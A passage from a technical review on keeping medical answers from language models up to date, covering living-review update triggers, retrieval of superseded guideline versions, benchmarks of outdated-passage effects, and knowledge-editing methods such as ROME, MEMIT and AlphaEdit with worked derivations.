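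Cochrane nevertheless discourages these methods for ordinary updates. Schmid and Chandler give an expert panel's reasons in *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?* A review should report the best current estimate and its uncertainty, whatever earlier versions found, and leave readers to decide what to do. Readers face different decisions and may not accept a stopping rule chosen by the reviewers. Reviewers also have no control over when trials appear, so they cannot plan interim analyses as a trial's organisers can. The methods also have serious limitations when results differ between trials, as they often do. Deeks and colleagues explain that new trials can make the pooled estimate less certain under a random-effects analysis. They allow sequential methods as a secondary analysis if the protocol planned for it, and as the main analysis only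 for a series of trials designed from the start to be pooled.

A newer approach uses a statistic called an e-value, which lets researchers test at any time without raising the false-alarm rate, but trials may need more participants to detect a real effect. *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* (Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have fully implemented this approach only once, to pool six trials of vaccination in healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

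Much of the dispute depends on how the analysis will be used. The panel's argument is persuasive for a published estimate, which readers can weigh for themselves. But when one team uses the estimate to decide whether to update, a stricter threshold for early, thin evidence makes more sense.

Living review teams usually set triggers that rely on judgement about the size and importance of a change. *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, a protocol, commits its team to checking every three months and updating only if new information is likely to make a substantial difference. *A Living Database of HIV Implementation Research (LIVE Project)* describes three planned responses to its six-monthly searches. If a search finds nothing, the team changes only the search date. If it finds studies that probably won't alter the conclusions, the team extracts their data without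 a new analysis. If it finds evidence critical to a guideline, the team runs and publishes a new meta-analysis. The protocol *Comparative effects of treatments for geographic atrophy secondary to age-related macular degeneration* has the team compare each confidence interval with the smallest difference that would matter, rather than rely on statistical significance alone. These plans don't show how well the triggers work in practice.

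### Triggers for each claim a model makes

For a deployed model, it makes sense to decide on updates one claim at a time. Maintainers could give each record in their bank of dated questions its own trigger, met when the correct answer has changed and the model still gives the old one. The second condition matters because a model with web search may already have found the new answer. Review teams need only the first, because a published review stays the same until someone revises it.

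For most claims, a new version of a guideline or living review would trigger an update, so maintainers would rarely need to pool trials themselves. A few claims need a faster trigger. The table applies this approach to cases discussed earlier.

| Claim | Possible trigger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| How long a child with a urinary infection should take antibiotics | A paediatric society changes its guidance | Replace the old range |
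| Which drugs have approval for ankylosing spondylitis | A regulator approves or withdraws a drug | Correct the list |
| Whether to give beta-blockers after a heart attack if the heart still pumps normally | A large trial or pooled analysis contradicts the guideline | Report the guideline, and add that newer trials found no benefit |
| Whether sacituzumab govitecan is a recommended option in European urology guidance | A new version stops recommending it | Withdraw the recommendation |

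Several triggers will often fire at once, so maintainers need to decide which to handle first. They could multiply three estimates: how much harm the outdated answer could do, how often people ask the question, and how likely it is that the right answer has changed. Each has a precedent in reviewing. Ahmadzai and colleagues gave weight to harm, the 2016 panel treated downloads as a sign of demand, and Takwoingi and colleagues estimated the chance of a changed conclusion. Garner and colleagues also describe a method that compares the expected health gain from an update with the days of work it requires, though only its developers had validated it. Nobody has shown that multiplying the three estimates works for language models.

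The harm score is the weakest part. Suppose users ask about a child's antibiotics 20,000 times a month, with a harm score of 1 and a 90% chance that the answer has changed. The product is 18,000. They ask about a dangerous drug interaction only 200 times a month, with a harm score of 50 and a 60% chance of change. That product is 6,000, so the drug interaction is reviewed later. Whether this order is right depends almost entirely on the choice of 50. A safer rule would send any claim that could cause death or serious injury to the front of the queue, much as one harmful conclusion could give a whole review high priority.

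Checking more claims also produces more false alarms. If maintainers watch 1,000 claims and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can expect up to 50 per round. Before changing anything, they should ask the question again in several wordings and confirm the new answer in a second source.

### Preprints and the cost of haste

Preprints make it harder to decide when to update, because they can appear months before a journal publishes the same trial. Waiting for the journal leaves users with old advice, but early results can mislead even when researchers conduct the trial honestly. Seidler and colleagues warn that pooling results too soon can exaggerate a benefit, since striking results tend to appear first and some trials stop early because they look successful.

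When a preprint bears on a claim, maintainers could put the claim on a watch list without changing the model's answer. They could then check trial registers for larger studies that are close to finishing. The US agency did something similar when it postponed updating a review of prostate cancer treatments because the results of a major trial were due. Evidence of serious harm might justify adding a temporary caution to the answer right away, because a caution is easier to withdraw than a changed recommendation.

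Shekelle and colleagues describe the risk of deleting a conclusion too hastily. In 2009 they wrote that a conclusion about endoscopic treatments for acid reflux "should be deleted" because manufacturers had withdrawn the procedures from the market. But one of the three procedures had stayed in use, another later returned, and new ones appeared. The conclusion needed revising, and deleting it would have left a gap.

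A review team can restore a deleted passage from the previous version, and maintainers of a retrieval index can restore a document in much the same way. A change to a model's weights is harder to undo on its own, because going back to a saved copy also discards every other change made since that copy was saved. Restoring a document or earlier weights also doesn't help people who have already acted on the wrong answer.

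Decision theory gives a rough threshold for updating. Let *p* be the probability that the new answer is right, *O* the harm of keeping the old answer if the new one is right, and *N* the harm of switching if the old one is right, including the effort of reversing the change. Updating is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *N* ÷ (*N* + *O*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a change to the weights makes a mistaken update three times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold rises to 75%. If keeping a wrong old answer could do nine times as much harm as switching to a wrong new one, the threshold is 10%. Maintainers will seldom know these numbers well, but they can use the formula to see why the same evidence might justify changing a document today and leaving the weights alone.

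### When to stop

Living reviews need a plan for stopping as well as for updating. The reporting guideline *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* lists several proposed reasons to retire one: the evidence has become conclusive, the question matters less, no more studies are expected, or funding has run out. Schmid and Chandler consider the evidence on an outcome conclusive enough to stop updating only when the benefit is convincing or the treatment causes serious harm, and neither new data nor changes in practice are likely to alter that. As Heron and colleagues note, the *BMJ* instead gives each living review two years, after which editors and authors decide whether to continue.

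Teams often stop updating living reviews without telling anyone. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* cites a survey of 76 living reviews, none of which carried a retirement notice. Among those with a set schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update.

Maintainers of a model cannot retire a claim so completely, because the model will keep answering questions about it. They could check a settled claim yearly instead of monthly and keep its safety alerts running. The alerts matter because later evidence can call a settled claim into question, as in an example from Garner and colleagues. Doctors had long considered it settled that giving steroids before a premature birth benefits the baby, and saw no need for further trials. In 2015 a large trial in low- and middle-income countries found that programmes promoting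 the treatment increased deaths among newborns.

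## Updating what a model retrieves

Changing the documents a model retrieves is usually the quickest way to update a claim. But if maintainers add a new guideline to the index and leave the old one there, a search may well return the old one first.

### Why a search returns the old version

A retrieval system splits each document into short passages and turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question, then looks for the passages whose vectors are most similar. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, give the usual score as a dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

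score = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. The formula has no term for the passage's date. Neither does BM25, a common keyword method that scores a passage by how often it contains the question's words and how rare those words are.

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Someone asking how long they have won't mention either number, so the question matches both versions almost equally well. A parent's question about antibiotics similarly matches both "seven to 14 days" and "seven days or fewer".

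In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of the notes that AI agents store for later use, similarity search ranked the current version of a fact first only 46.4% of the time. That is close to picking a version at random, so the current version becomes less likely to rank first each time a fact changes. An index that kept all 57 versions of Australia's COVID-19 guideline without labels could hold dozens of outdated copies of a recommendation alongside the current one.

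### Adding a new version

Maintainers first add the new document and give each of its passages an identifier. When they are only correcting a document, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting all its old passages before inserting the new ones, so that no stray fragments remain. It also recommends labeling each passage with a version number and indexing date, so that maintainers can later tell which version a model retrieved. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that identifies a document by its web address where possible, because titles change, and skips any document whose text has not changed. A new edition of a guideline should get its own version number, so that the previous edition can stay in the collection.

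The next step is to mark what the new document replaces. Some guidelines name the edition they replace, but many files in a hospital's collection don't. In *GVD*, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) group documents into families by comparing them in pairs and checking how far the rules in each cover the rules in the other. This works even when two editions differ in length and wording. Their system sends only consequential changes to a human reviewer. Maintainers should mark individual recommendations where they can, because a living guideline often changes one and keeps the rest. A retracted paper needs a different label, because there may be nothing newer to replace it.

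Two documents can also disagree without either being out of date. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) labels each fact as active, deprecated or contested. A newer value replaces an older one only if at least two independent sources support it. If neither value has enough support, the system marks both as contested and tells the model that the sources disagree. This works for facts with a single right answer, such as who runs a company. But medical societies can reasonably give different advice, so a new guideline should normally replace only earlier advice from the same body. In the case of conflicting guidelines on chronic fatigue syndrome, *ARCagent* (2026) argues that an index must include every coexisting and superseded version to avoid suppressing any position.

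Each recommendation then needs validity dates. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the date when a document entered the collection from the period when its rules apply. The two can be years apart, and rules in the same document can apply for different periods. In one example, students who enrolled before 2021 still follow the old graduation rules. If the text gives no start date, Zerhoudi and colleagues use the document's own date. They leave the end date open until a replacement arrives.

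Re-indexing an old document can undo this work, for example when someone uploads a hospital leaflet again. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tested this with 130 changes to facts about software. A memory system that tracked replacements answered 98.5% of questions correctly. After Yadav re-entered the old statements, accuracy fell to 10.8% because the system treated each one as the latest update. A rule against reinstating retired values raised accuracy to 97.7%, but it would also block a genuine return to an old value.

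No rule can solve this from the order of the statements alone. The sequence of old value, new value, old value is the same whether someone has reread an old file or the advice has changed back. Advice does sometimes change back, as with the acid reflux procedure that returned to the market after its manufacturer had withdrawn it. The system needs separate evidence of a change, such as a notice from the guideline's publisher.

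Finally, maintainers rerun the questions that the update concerns, both with and without a date. Some databases take a while to make new passages searchable, so an immediate test can fail because of that delay alone. *ContextNest* (2026) suggests a useful design, with 30 questions that each target one changed fact and two copies of the index, one with the old versions and one without. If the model answers correctly only with the clean copy, retrieval is still returning old passages. If it fails with both, the right passage may be missing or the model may be misusing it. Maintainers who have also edited the model's weights should repeat the test, since an edit may change how much the model relies on retrieved documents.

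### Deleting, ranking lower or labelling

Deleting old versions of documents prevents a model from quoting them, but it also removes the evidence needed to answer questions about the past. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured this on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that changed over time, drawn from the revision histories of Wikipedia pages. An ordinary search found 49.7% of the relevant facts in its top 20 results, while a search of only the latest version of each document found essentially none.

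Automatic deletion can also remove the wrong fact. *StaleBench* includes a system that overwrites a stored fact when a new one looks similar enough. Of its 482 overwrites, 73 replaced a different fact altogether, and 26 facts disappeared completely. Marking the old entry as invalid instead of deleting it avoided the loss and required only extra storage space.

A gentler method is to rank older documents lower. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. Without adjustment for age, a current document appeared in the top five results for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Ranking older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70.2%. Age is a poor guide because many old documents are still correct; a guideline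 from 2018, for example, may be the latest on its subject.

Labels and validity dates let a system treat an old document that still applies differently from one that doesn't. Nam and colleagues retrieve passages by similarity and then re-rank them with a combined score:

score = (1 − *α*)*S* + *αT*

*S* is the similarity of the passage to the question, *T* measures how well the passage's dates fit, and *α* sets how much the dates matter. *T* equals *e*^(−*γz*), where *z* runs from 0 for the best-fitting dates among the candidates to 1 for the worst, and *γ* sets the size of the penalty.

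Suppose a parent asks today about antibiotics, and the old passage has a similarity of 0.82 to the question, against 0.80 for the new one. Let *α* be 0.5 and *γ* be 1. The new passage has *T* = 1 and scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. The old one has *T* = 0.37 and scores 0.41 + 0.18 = 0.59, so the new passage ranks first. For a question about 2015, the old one would score higher on date.

Nam and colleagues tested this on 12,000 questions about regulations, such as university rules and terms of service. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how close to the top it ranked the right documents. Keyword search scored 0.209 and their method 0.282. A strict filter that removed every passage with the wrong dates scored only 0.168, worse than ignoring dates. The same kind of filter scored 0.332 with perfect date information, so the strict filter probably failed because the dates it extracted were incomplete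 or wrong. A language model wrote the questions and documents, and real guidelines may be messier.

Filtering by validity dates has a drawback too. On TimeQA, it raised the share of retrieved facts that were valid at the time in question from 84.0% to 93.1%, and more than halved the share of answers containing contradictory facts, but it lowered the share of relevant facts found from 49.7% to 34.3%. The test provides little evidence about the value of status labels, because only 84 of the 69,903 facts in the collection were labeled deprecated.

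*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) links the versions of each document in order and tags every passage with its version. It also compares consecutive versions and stores a description of each difference, which would help with guidelines that don't list their own changes. On 100 questions about software documents, it answered 90% correctly with the model DeepSeek-R1 70B, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. On the 20 questions that named a version, the scores were 100% and 55%. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the overall scores were 55% and 47%, partly because that model was worse at identifying the type of question.

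An index can keep old versions of a fact without showing them to the model every time. In Yadav's test, a small model answered 95.4% of questions about the present correctly when given only the current value, but 84.6% when the context said that the value "was A; is now B". *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that keeps superseded entries but retrieves them only for questions about the past, which seems the best default.

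| Treatment of old versions | Questions about now | Questions about the past | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | No old passages to mislead the model | Evidence is gone | Deleting something still valid |
| Rank them lower | Fewer old passages, but some remain | Evidence is harder to find | Burying old advice that still applies |
| Label them and hide them by default | Few old passages if the labels are right | Evidence is available on request | Wrong or missing dates |

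### What an outdated passage does to an answer

Ouyang and colleagues measured how outdated passages affect answers to 10,000 questions about facts that had changed on Wikipedia during 2024. With each question, they gave Llama 3.1 70B one current passage and six related passages that didn't contain the answer. The model answered 92.6% of questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 4.6%. When an outdated passage replaced one of the six related ones, correct answers fell to 79.8% and wrong or misleading ones rose to 15.9%. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

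The best order for the passages depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B did best with the newest passage first, while Qwen 2.5 7B answered 37.9% of questions correctly in that order and 60.4% with the oldest first. Models gave more wrong answers when a search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing relevant, because they expressed uncertainty more often in the second case.

These are models from 2024, and Phan and Nguyen's work on the Vietnamese reform suggests that some newer ones cope much better with mixed passages. But *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which outdated documents made a model change answers it had previously got right. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models, which is a good reason to include the end date whenever an old passage has to be shown.

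The evidence from medicine is weaker. In *Contradictions in Context*, presented at ECIR 2026, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) wrote six patient questions about each of 1,476 medicines listed by Australia's drug regulator, such as how to use the drug and what side effects to expect. They gave five models abstracts of medical papers published between 1975 and 2025 and compared the models' answers with the regulator's patient leaflets. In one condition the models received the five highest-ranked abstracts, and in another the five that most contradicted the rest.

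Contradictory abstracts reduced the word overlap between answers and leaflets for every model, by 4% for Falcon3 and 20% for Mixtral. The paper reports an average fall of 18.2%, but the scores in its results table give about 12%. Most of that fall may not be due to contradiction. In a third condition, the models received the abstracts that contradicted the others least, and overlap still fell by about 9% on average, probably because these abstracts were less relevant to the question. Word overlap is a crude measure, since an answer can share most of its words with a leaflet and still give the wrong dose. The researchers also selected abstracts for contradiction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age.

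### When the model has the new text

Even when a search finds the right documents, the model still has to apply them. ChronoEvo, the set of 1,709 guideline changes described earlier, tests this step on its own. To build it, Zeng and colleagues started with the chains of guidelines that Guan and colleagues had assembled and kept only pairs in which the later document directly revised the earlier one. They had the full text of both documents for 379 pairs. GPT-5 listed 1,849 apparent changes in these pairs, then checked each one against both texts. The 1,709 changes that passed came from 308 pairs.

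The models had to update each old recommendation using supporting text from the new guideline, without seeing the finished wording. The table gives the shares of answers that reflected the direction of the change (recognition), that were clinically correct, and that included every clinically important part of the change (full incorporation).

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
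|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
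| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9% | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Larger models did somewhat better, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation hardly narrowed. Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, fully incorporated 4.7 percentage points more of the changes, but the gap shrank by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The larger Mistral model was no better than the smaller one at full incorporation. MedGemma's medical training didn't solve the problem either.

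Zeng and colleagues examined Qwen3-4B's answers most closely. When a guideline replaced one piece of advice with another, the model recognised the change 94.5% of the time but fully incorporated it only 41.1% of the time. When a guideline removed advice without replacing it, the model fully incorporated the change 72.0% of the time. There were only 73 replacements and 75 removals, and the differences across all 12 types of change were not statistically significant. The length of the new recommendation was a clearer factor, and the model was much less likely to fully incorporate longer ones.

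When Qwen3-4B failed, it usually left something out, got the strength of a recommendation wrong or applied it to the wrong patients. It repeated the old advice in only 5.9% of its answers. This happened most often when the guideline had changed only the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) and least often when the guideline had added something new (3.0%).

One remedy is to tell the model to prioritize the new evidence. With that instruction, Qwen3-4B retained old advice in 4.3% of answers, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation of the new evidence went from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The instruction helps when a model confuses old and new evidence, but not when it omits a condition stated in the new text.

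The two physicians who checked 300 answers found much the same gap as GPT-5 did. They judged that 92.3% of the answers recognised the change and 52.0% fully incorporated it. GPT-5 put full incorporation at 57.3% for the same answers, so the automatic scores may be slightly too high. The physicians were an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, but the guidelines came from many specialties. Before discussing their disagreements, they differed on full incorporation for 12% of the answers.

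Some of the gap may come from the test's design. The prompt asked for a concise recommendation, which encourages a model to leave out detail. Qwen3-4B also ran with step-by-step reasoning off. The supporting text was an excerpt, and if it omitted part of a recommendation, a model could supply that part only from stored knowledge. But the physicians found many of the incomplete answers clinically wrong, so the request for concise answers can't explain all of the failures. Models need a current index because outdated passages mislead them, but a current index alone is not enough.

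### Checking each qualifier

A qualifier is any detail that limits a recommendation, such as which patients it covers, the dose, or how strongly the guideline supports it. Maintainers can list the qualifiers for each claim in their question bank, then compare the model's answer with the revised text one qualifier at a time. This catches answers that get the direction of a change right but the details wrong.

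Using the Spanish guideline on rectal cancer in the sample record above, a model might answer, "Patients whose rectal cancer responds to treatment no longer need surgery and can be monitored." This answer reflects the new acceptance of watch and wait but fails on most of the details.

| Qualifier | Revised guideline | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Localised cancer | Any rectal cancer | Too broad |
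| Response | Complete and well documented | Any response | Too broad |
| Earlier treatment | Given before planned surgery | "Treatment" | Vague |
| Strength | Doctors should present it as an option | Surgery is unnecessary | Overstated |

The second error is probably the most dangerous, because a patient whose tumour had only shrunk might decide against an operation. The vague reference to treatment matters less. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* compares guideline editions using a test that is also useful for telling serious errors from minor ones. A difference counts only if it would lead a clinician to a different concrete decision, such as ordering another test or prescribing another dose.

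A second language model could make the first comparison, as long as it sees the revised text and the list of qualifiers. It will sometimes flag correct answers, so maintainers should mix in answers they know to be complete and count the false alarms. A clinician should still read any answer that fails on a qualifier affecting who gets a treatment or how much they get.

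## Editing facts in a model's weights

A current index can't help when a model answers without searching. Knowledge editing changes the knowledge stored in the model's weights. In the best-known approach, locate-and-edit, researchers find the part of the network that supplies a fact and calculate a small change to the weights there. This requires access to the weights, so a hospital that rents a hosted model can't do it.

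### A layer as a memory

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested which of these vectors matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the vectors. Next they added random noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then reran the noisy prompts, restoring one original vector at a time. Restoring the vector for the last token of the name, around layer 15 of 48, recovered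 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. At that token, the feed-forward parts had a much larger effect than attention.

The researchers concluded that a feed-forward part in the middle layers works like a memory. It takes in a key, a vector *k* that represents the subject, and outputs a value, a vector *v* that represents what the model associates with that subject. A weight matrix *W* maps the key to the value (*v* = *Wk*), so the researchers change the fact by changing *W*.

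### Deriving the ROME update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) first computes a key and a value for the new fact. It gets the key, *k*∗, by running the subject's name through the model after various short random prefixes and averaging the vectors at the last token of the name. It finds the value, *v*∗, by adjusting a trial vector until the model gives the new answer. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "[subject] is a", to limit other changes in how the model represents the subject.

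The rest is algebra. Let *K* be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and let *V* hold the matching values. ROME assumes that training has brought *WK* as close as possible to *V*, in total squared error. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

*WC* = *VK*ᵀ, where *C* = *KK*ᵀ

The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. The new matrix, *W*′, should keep the same error small, but it must also satisfy *W*′*k*∗ = *v*∗ exactly. A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, enforces that condition and adds one term:

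*W*′*C* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*∗ᵀ. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹, the inverse of *C*, then gives

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply both sides by *k*∗ and replace *W*′*k*∗ with *v*∗. The result is Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗), so the whole update is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

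The term *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ is the correction, the gap between the value the fact should have and the one it has now. Every other key *k* also receives some share of that correction:

share = (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

The share is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key at right angles to *C*⁻¹*k*∗. The matrix *C* records which directions are most common among existing keys, and using its inverse reduces the change along those directions. Because there is no list of everything a model knows, Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from Wikipedia text.

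### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the vectors have two numbers, and *W* and *C* are both the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The fact to edit has the key *k*∗ = (1, 0), and its new value should be *v*∗ = (0, 1). The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, and a key's share of the correction is its first number. The new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

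| Key | Share of the correction | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated fact | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related fact | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit corrected the intended fact and left the unrelated one alone, but it also changed the related one. If the edit concerned antibiotics for urinary infections in children, the third key might stand for the same infection in adults, for whom the advice hasn't changed. Some spread is useful, because a reworded question about children will produce a slightly different key and should still get the new answer. The formula treats a rewording and a neighbouring fact the same way, since both are keys close to the edited one.

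A different *C* can protect the related fact, but the edit may then affect a key it previously left unchanged. Suppose existing keys use the direction (0.6, 0.8) ten times as heavily as the direction at right angles to it. The related key's share then falls from 60% to 9%, but the share for (0, 1) goes from zero to −64%.

Repairing the damage with a second edit doesn't work well either, because later edits can partly undo earlier ones. If *C* is the identity again, a second ROME edit can restore the old value of the key (0.6, 0.8), but it moves the value of the first edited fact from (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64).

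### Writing many facts at once

A guideline update may change dozens of answers, so maintainers would want to write them together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to do this. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys in a matrix *K*₁ and the corrections they need in a matrix *R*. It then looks for the change Δ that gives the smallest total error over old and new facts together:

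Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*C*₀ serves the same role as *C*, but is multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as imposing the new fact as an exact constraint, and MEMIT as finding a least-squares compromise between the new fact and the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with *C*₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the edited fact only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to change one fact without disturbing others.

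MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, it edits six layers. The first makes a sixth of the correction, the second makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes the rest. After MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, the model's top prediction was the new answer for 96.7% of them. The model's accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME was applied to the same facts one at a time, the model got only 21.0% of them right.

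Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect old facts more strictly. They take a large sample of facts to preserve, whose keys form a matrix *K*₀, and find the directions that those keys hardly use. They then multiply the change by a projection matrix *P*, which removes everything outside those directions. Since Δ*PK*₀ = 0,

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

and the preserved facts keep their values. An extra term in the calculation protects earlier edits too. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the score for facts that should not have changed was 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% before editing.

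The two-dimensional example shows some of the protection's limits. If (0.6, 0.8) is the preserved key, the change can use only the direction at right angles to it. Leaving aside a term that keeps changes small, this is enough to correct the edited fact and leave the related one unchanged. But the unrelated fact, which was not listed for preservation, moves from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). Preserving it too would leave no direction free, making any edit impossible. In practice, AlphaEdit estimates *K*₀ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia and treats a direction as unused if the sampled keys use it very little. A dosing rule that appears only in specialist guidelines may therefore have no protection.

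### Editors that leave the weights alone

Other editors keep new facts in a separate memory. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) describes two. GRACE stores a small set of edited parameters for each new fact and applies them when a question resembles the one they were made for. WISE keeps one memory for the original knowledge and another for all the edits, and a router chooses between them. The simplest option is in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt. This is effectively retrieval with a very short document, and it works on hosted models.

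These edits are easier to reverse. Maintainers can delete one GRACE entry or one line of a prompt without changing anything else. Switching off WISE's second memory restores the original model but discards all the edits.

Undoing a ROME edit is harder once other edits have followed it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the edit adds one matrix to the weights, so anyone who saved that matrix can subtract it. But later edits depend on the earlier one. In the example, if maintainers subtract the first edit after making the second, the related fact that the second edit had corrected moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.2). They would have to recalculate every later edit or go back to a saved copy.

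Storing edits in a separate memory can still change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. Jung and colleagues ran five tests of general ability after a long series of edits. With GRACE, Llama 3.1 8B's scores did not change. With WISE, its score fell from 50.3% to 12.9% on a reading test and from 53.2% to 20.9% on a test of following instructions. Presumably WISE's router sent many unrelated questions to the wrong memory.

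### How researchers score an edit

Most studies report three scores. The examples in the table assume an edit that changes the answer for a child's urinary infection to "seven days or fewer".

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success (also "reliability" or "efficacy") | Whether the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit | "How long should a child with a urinary infection take antibiotics?" |
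| Paraphrase generalisation | Whether it gives the new answer to a reworded question | "My daughter has a UTI. When can she stop the medicine?" |
| Locality (also "specificity") | Whether answers that should stay the same do | "How long should an adult with pneumonia take antibiotics?" |

Some studies add a fourth score for ripple effects. The locality score depends heavily on which questions researchers choose. One common dataset, zsRE, asks about a randomly chosen fact. When Meng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to insert facts into GPT-2 XL, accuracy on these questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. They then built a harder dataset, CounterFact, which asks about close neighbours of the edited subject. On those questions, fine-tuning lowered the score from 78.1% to 40.4%, while ROME kept it at 75.4%. Locality questions for a medical edit should therefore cover neighbouring patients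 and drugs, because a random question would probably miss the damage.

CounterFact has two weaknesses as a guide to updating. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write neither. The new "facts" are also deliberately false, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Maintainers need to correct a model's errors, which earlier work cited by Hase and colleagues found harder than inserting falsehoods.

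### When the model has to write its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether high scores on such tests carry over to ordinary use. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and kept, for each model, the ones it had got wrong. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model so that edits could not interfere with each other. They scored the edits once in the usual way and once by having another language model judge what the edited model wrote freely when given normal instructions. The table shows edit success for Llama 2 7B.

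| Editor | Usual test | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND (a second network predicts the change) | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| **Average** | **96.8%** | **38.5%** |

One cause is a shortcut called teacher forcing. If the right answer is "seven days or fewer", the usual method tests the third word by giving the model "seven days" and checking which word it predicts next, even if the model would have started with "ten". The model can therefore get credit for later words in an answer it would not have started. In real use, it continues from its own words, so one early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong.

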